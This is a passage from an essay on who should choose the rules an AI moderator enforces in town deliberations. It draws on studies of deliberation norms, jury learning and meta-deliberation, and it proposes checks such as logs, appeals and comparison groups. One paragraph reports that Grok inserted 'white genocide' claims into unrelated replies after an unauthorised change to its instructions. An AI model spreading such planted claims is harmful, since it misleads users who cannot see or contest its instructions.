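Enríquez and his co-authors consider these four necessary and sufficient. They leave out transparency, for example, because a manipulative system could explain how it works and still undermine deliberation.

The principles rule out some moderators, such as one that decides the street's future itself, but they don't settle what to do about B. Respect is a reason to suggest that she replace "you people", but equality is a reason to make sure the group hears her complaint as she put it, so somebody still has to decide which principle matters more.

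Enríquez and colleagues also distinguish AI that enforces norms, which risks paternalism, from AI that helps people meet norms they already endorse. By that test, a developer can't choose the standard alone, because only the residents can say which norms they endorse.

The council knows why it called the meeting, and it has to defend the result to voters. It can also fit the rules to the purpose, since a meeting to collect experiences needs different rules from one to choose between two finished plans. But the council may want a particular result. If it already favours the closure, it has a reason to prefer a moderator that asks for evidence, because it paid for the traffic counts and B has only her mother's experience. It could choose that moderator sincerely, believing that asking for evidence is neutral.

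### Experts who disagree

Experts disagree with each other about what the standard should be, which weakens the argument for letting them choose it. That argument is that they have seen many discussions and know how well-meant rules go wrong.

In July 2026, DemocracyNext, an institute that promotes citizens' assemblies, proposed judging AI by whether people end a discussion more capable than they started. Its paper, *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026), describes seven "muscles" that people strengthen with practice, including reasoning, dialogue and vulnerability, which covers sharing feelings and tolerating conflict. If an AI weighs the arguments on each side, people get less practice at doing it themselves.

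Chwalisz and her co-authors, like Enríquez and his, want AI to support citizens and not replace them, but the two papers give different advice about rewording and timers. Chwalisz and her co-authors list software that smooths harsh language among the uses that can weaken people's abilities, while Enríquez and his co-authors recommend offering people alternative wording. Chwalisz and her co-authors also warn against AI moderators that enforce rigid speaking times regardless of context or emotion, and prefer AI that privately advises inexperienced human facilitators. Enríquez and his co-authors cite the Stanford platform's automated turn-taking as a way to give people equal opportunities to speak. A town therefore can't decide whether to use a timer from the papers' shared aim alone.

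Experts can also have interests of their own. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland helped develop Deliberation.io, one of the platforms they praise, and one of Chwalisz's co-authors runs Dembrane, a civic technology company. Their arguments may still be right, but a town should know about these connections before it asks them to choose its rules.

Professional facilitators have yet another view. In *Norms of Deliberation*, Mansbridge, Hartz-Karp and colleagues (2006) sent recordings of ten small-group discussions to ten facilitators and deliberately didn't define good discussion. The facilitators marked moments as good or problematic and explained why, and the researchers then looked for the standards behind those explanations.

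The facilitators cared most about a good atmosphere and progress on the group's task. All ten valued a free flow of ideas, but only four mentioned reason or rationality as an ideal. They welcomed emotion when it deepened the discussion, but not when it made people defensive. Six spoke favourably of "common ground", and only two talked about a common good.

These priorities partly reflect the facilitators' job. Mansbridge and colleagues point out that groups pay facilitators, who want participants to leave satisfied and invite them back. Enríquez and colleagues, by contrast, put good deliberation ahead of how participants feel about it.

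The facilitators also disagreed among themselves. One saw it as a problem that an "angry farmer" hadn't changed his ideas, though an agonist would think he had a right to keep them. Another thought the best deliberation happened when people challenged each other. A third complained that having participants raise their hands "stifles genuine dialogue", although the Stanford platform's queue works in much the same way.

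All ten facilitators were white and middle-class, and nine were American. Mansbridge and her co-authors expect that groups such as poor people, African Americans or bankers would have judged the discussions differently. A town could use the same method to see whether its own residents differ. It could play them a recording of an earlier meeting, ask them to mark the good and bad moments, and compare the marks of B's neighbours with those of A's supporters. A developer would learn more about the town's standards this way than from a survey that asked whether people value "respect".

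### Participants and the people who stay away

One of the facilitators faulted a group's moderator because members had no chance to shape or endorse the ground rules. That objection is the best argument for letting participants choose, since they have to follow the rules, and B may find it easier to accept a request for evidence if she helped write the rule behind it. But if most of the group argues like A, it may choose rules that suit A.

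The people who turn up may also be unusually comfortable with AI. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, surveyed 1,850 people in Germany in February 2025, using a sample that matched the adult population. Each person read descriptions of six tasks in a public discussion, such as summarising or fact-checking. AI did three and people did the other three. When AI did the task, respondents were on average 0.30 points less willing to take part (about 0.15 standard deviations) and rated the discussion's quality 0.29 points lower (about 0.22 standard deviations). Both effects are modest.

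People who saw large benefits or few risks in AI showed little or no reluctance. Each extra point of perceived risk widened the gap in willingness by 0.13 points. Respondents were especially wary of AI that summarised or organised arguments, but they viewed AI and human fact-checkers about equally.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch described these systems to people without letting them try one. Using one might change their minds, since participants in the Habermas Machine experiments preferred its statements to a human mediator's. But residents deciding whether to attend have usually not tried the moderator either. If sceptics stay home, participants will choose its rules without hearing from the people who trust it least.

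Asking the wider public would include those sceptics and B's mother, who may never attend a meeting but has to live with the decision. But few residents would study a moderator's instructions, and most would have no reason to think about people who argue differently from them. A panel of randomly selected residents could study the instructions properly. The town should let people join the panel without using AI, or the sceptics will be missing again.

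### Deliberating about the rules

The political scientist Claudia Landwehr thinks citizens should deliberate about how they deliberate, which she calls meta-deliberation. *Democratic Meta-Deliberation* (Landwehr, 2015) discusses governments that take conflicts out of politics by handing decisions to appointed bodies. Helena Seibicke, who reported on a seminar where Landwehr presented an earlier version of the argument, summarised her central claim as being that the process of designing such bodies can and should be made democratic, even though the bodies themselves can't be. An AI moderator is similar because nobody elects it and residents can't debate each intervention as it happens, but they can debate its instructions.

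Landwehr gives further reasons in *Disturbances Take Precedence*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council. People who lose a vote stay loyal to the system only if they trust its procedures and think they could win next time. She also expects people to be more equal when they discuss rules than when they discuss policy. Someone who knows far less than others about traffic has still made decisions with other people in her family, and perhaps at a school or sports club. In Landwehr's experience with citizens in Germany, most were willing and able to discuss rules.

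She also describes how Republican readers of the *Dallas Morning News* were angry about its coverage of the Trump administration after the 2016 election. The editors invited a group of them to discuss it, and conceded that their gleeful tone had been out of place but kept their view of the administration. A and B might similarly agree that the moderator shouldn't question only one of them, and still disagree about the street.

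This example is encouraging, but it doesn't show that people are more equal when they discuss rules. If A chairs meetings for a living, A may also be better than B at arguing about procedure.

A more basic difficulty is that a discussion about rules also needs rules. Suppose the residents meet to decide whether the moderator should ask for evidence. If the moderator asks B for evidence that such requests are unfair, it is already applying the rule she objects to. The residents could first meet to choose rules for this discussion, but that meeting would also need rules, and so on.

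Landwehr's essay shows how easily a moderator can impose a standard from the start. She borrows a method of group work in which people say "I feel dominated when you interrupt me" instead of calling someone domineering. Many groups would find this helpful. But a moderator that used it in the meeting about rules would ask B to rephrase "you people never think of us" before the residents had agreed to such a rule.

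### Defaults that people can change

The residents could avoid the endless series of meetings by starting with provisional rules, which nobody would have to prove right beforehand. The town might begin with shared speaking time and a ban on threats, then let residents revise these rules. Landwehr's essay supports this approach. Every procedure benefits some people more than others, so she thinks people must always be free to contest it and must keep renewing their agreement.

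This works only if the people whom a default harms have a real chance to change it. Suppose twelve residents meet under a default that instead requires evidence, and B and two neighbours object. If a change needs a majority, the other nine can ignore them. The town could let any three residents force a review, and have the rule expire after a few meetings unless a majority renews it. The nine could still keep the rule, but they would have to listen to the objection and defend the rule. The moderator should also suspend the disputed rule during the review, so that B doesn't have to argue under it.

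Some protections should be harder to remove. If a majority voted to mute B, she would be unable to challenge that decision or any later one. The default should therefore always protect people's ability to take part in the next review. This reasoning applies whether evidence or stories make better arguments.

Reviews also take time. If ten people on the Stanford platform spent 15 minutes of an hour-long session on the rules, each would have two and a half minutes to discuss the street instead of four. A panel could review the rules for many groups at once, and should do so before the town votes, because a better rule won't help B much once the street is closed.

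Provisional rules don't remove the regress completely, because someone still has to write the first default and decide how many people it takes to force a review. But they make a bad starting point less harmful, which is probably as much as a town can expect.

### Whose judgment the software copies

Residents who agree on a rule may still disagree about how to apply it. Suppose they want the moderator to step in when a remark is abusive. Some will think "you people never think of us" is abusive, and others won't. Such disagreement is common. In the dataset used in *Jury Learning* (Gordon et al., 2022), annotators disagreed 35.9% of the time about whether a comment was toxic. Developers often train classifiers on the majority's answer, so the software learns nothing from the people who disagreed with it.

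Jury learning makes the operator state whose judgments should count. It works as follows:

1. Many people rate comments and answer questions about themselves, such as their age and politics.
2. A model learns to predict how each of these people would rate a comment that nobody has seen before.
3. The operator describes a jury, for example six women and six men.
4. The software draws many juries that fit this description and predicts each juror's rating.
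5. It averages the ratings within each jury and takes the median of these averages as the verdict. It also reports how many juries would have decided differently.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Ratings run from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic), and a 12-person jury finds a comment toxic if its average rating is above 1. The model predicts that B's remark would get an average rating of 0.4 from people who care for someone with limited mobility and 1.4 from other residents.

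| Carers | Other residents | Average rating | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | (3 × 0.4 + 9 × 1.4) / 12 = 1.15 | Toxic |
| 4 | 8 | (4 × 0.4 + 8 × 1.4) / 12 = 1.07 | Toxic |
| 5 | 7 | (5 × 0.4 + 7 × 1.4) / 12 = 0.98 | Not toxic |

Giving two more seats to carers reverses the verdict, even though B's words and the predicted ratings stay the same. The software can search for the smallest change that would reverse a verdict, so the operator can see how much the verdict depends on the choice of jury.

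Gordon and colleagues found that their model's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier. The average error fell further for Black annotators, from 1.12 to 0.65. The researchers also asked moderators of online communities to design juries for an imaginary platform. In the 16 juries they analysed, the share of non-white jurors was 2.9 times as large as in the original data. These juries reached a different verdict from a standard classifier on 14% of comments, although some of the difference may have come from the new model rather than the new jurors.

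Jury learning makes the choice of jurors explicit, but it doesn't settle who should choose them. An operator who wanted to silence B could fill the jury with people likely to find her rude. Predicted jurors also can't ask B what she meant or persuade each other. These annotators rated single comments for toxicity, so a town would need new ratings to train a moderator to recognize when A has answered B.

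Real juries avoid some of these problems. *Examining the Impact of Digital Jury Moderation* (Micek and Solovey, 2024) compared political posts moderated by juries of social media users with posts handled by Reddit's appointed moderators. After two weeks, neither system had a significant effect on how far apart users were ideologically or how they felt about the other party. Liberal and conservative jurors both found the process fair, but conservatives saw it as a less legitimate use of the platform's power than liberals did. A town that used juries might still have to persuade some residents that juries should have this power.

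### Who has written the rules so far

In the recent deployments with detailed public descriptions, developers and organisers wrote most of the rules. On the Stanford platform, which the 2025 trial in Nepal used, the designers chose the queue and the timer, and organisers approve the listed arguments.

Some platforms give communities more control. According to Enríquez and his co-authors, communities can adapt, audit and democratically govern Deliberation.io's AI components. Organisations that use Decidim, an open-source participation platform, can influence how it develops. Polis publishes its clustering software, so outsiders can check how it identifies agreement. But Enríquez and his co-authors give no example of residents writing a moderator's instructions, and a town with no programmers may keep the default settings.

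The public has much less control over Grok, which X users often ask to judge their arguments. Its developer, xAI, writes its instructions. In May 2025, Grok began to mention claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the instructions and said it would start publishing them. Users had no say in the change, which affected conversations across the platform.

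### How to check a moderator

Whoever chooses the standard, other people need ways to find out how the moderator applies it. The table compares five checks.

| Check | What it could reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the instructions and every change to them | The standard the moderator is meant to apply, and when somebody changed it | How the model interprets the instructions |
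| Log every intervention and the messages before it | Whether the moderator questions some people more than others | Moments when it should have spoken but didn't, unless someone reads the full transcript |
| Let residents appeal to a person | Which interventions people consider unfair, and how often a human agrees | Harm to people who leave without complaining |
| Run some groups without a moderator | The moderator's overall effect on the discussion and the result | Whether opinions changed through learning or steering |
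| Use different moderators in different groups | Whether the result depends on the model or its instructions | Biases that all the moderators share |

If the log showed that 30 of the moderator's 40 requests for evidence went to people who opposed the closure, that would not by itself prove unfairness, because opponents may have made more unsupported claims. The town could ask one supporter and one opponent to read the transcripts separately and mark the claims that needed support. If both found about as many on each side, the moderator was probably treating opponents more harshly. The town should remove names first and limit who can read the log, because it may contain details of B's mother's health.

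An appeal should go to someone who can act during the meeting. If B wins her appeal a week later, the group has already discussed the street with a request for evidence still attached to her story. The person who hears appeals also shouldn't work for the developer or for the council department that proposed the closure.

A town can use comparison groups to test the standard as well as the model by giving the same model one set of instructions in some groups and a different set in others. Each town will have too few groups to detect small effects alone, so towns that use the same moderator could combine their results.

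Enríquez and his co-authors also want platforms to make AI assistance optional and to accept independent evaluation. Optional assistance provides another check. If B's neighbours turn it off much more often than A's supporters do, the town should ask them why. Independent evaluators need access to complete logs, or the developer could show them only the discussions that went well. Before the first meeting, the council should announce which findings would make it change the moderator or switch it off. Otherwise it could explain away an awkward result once it knew which side had benefited.
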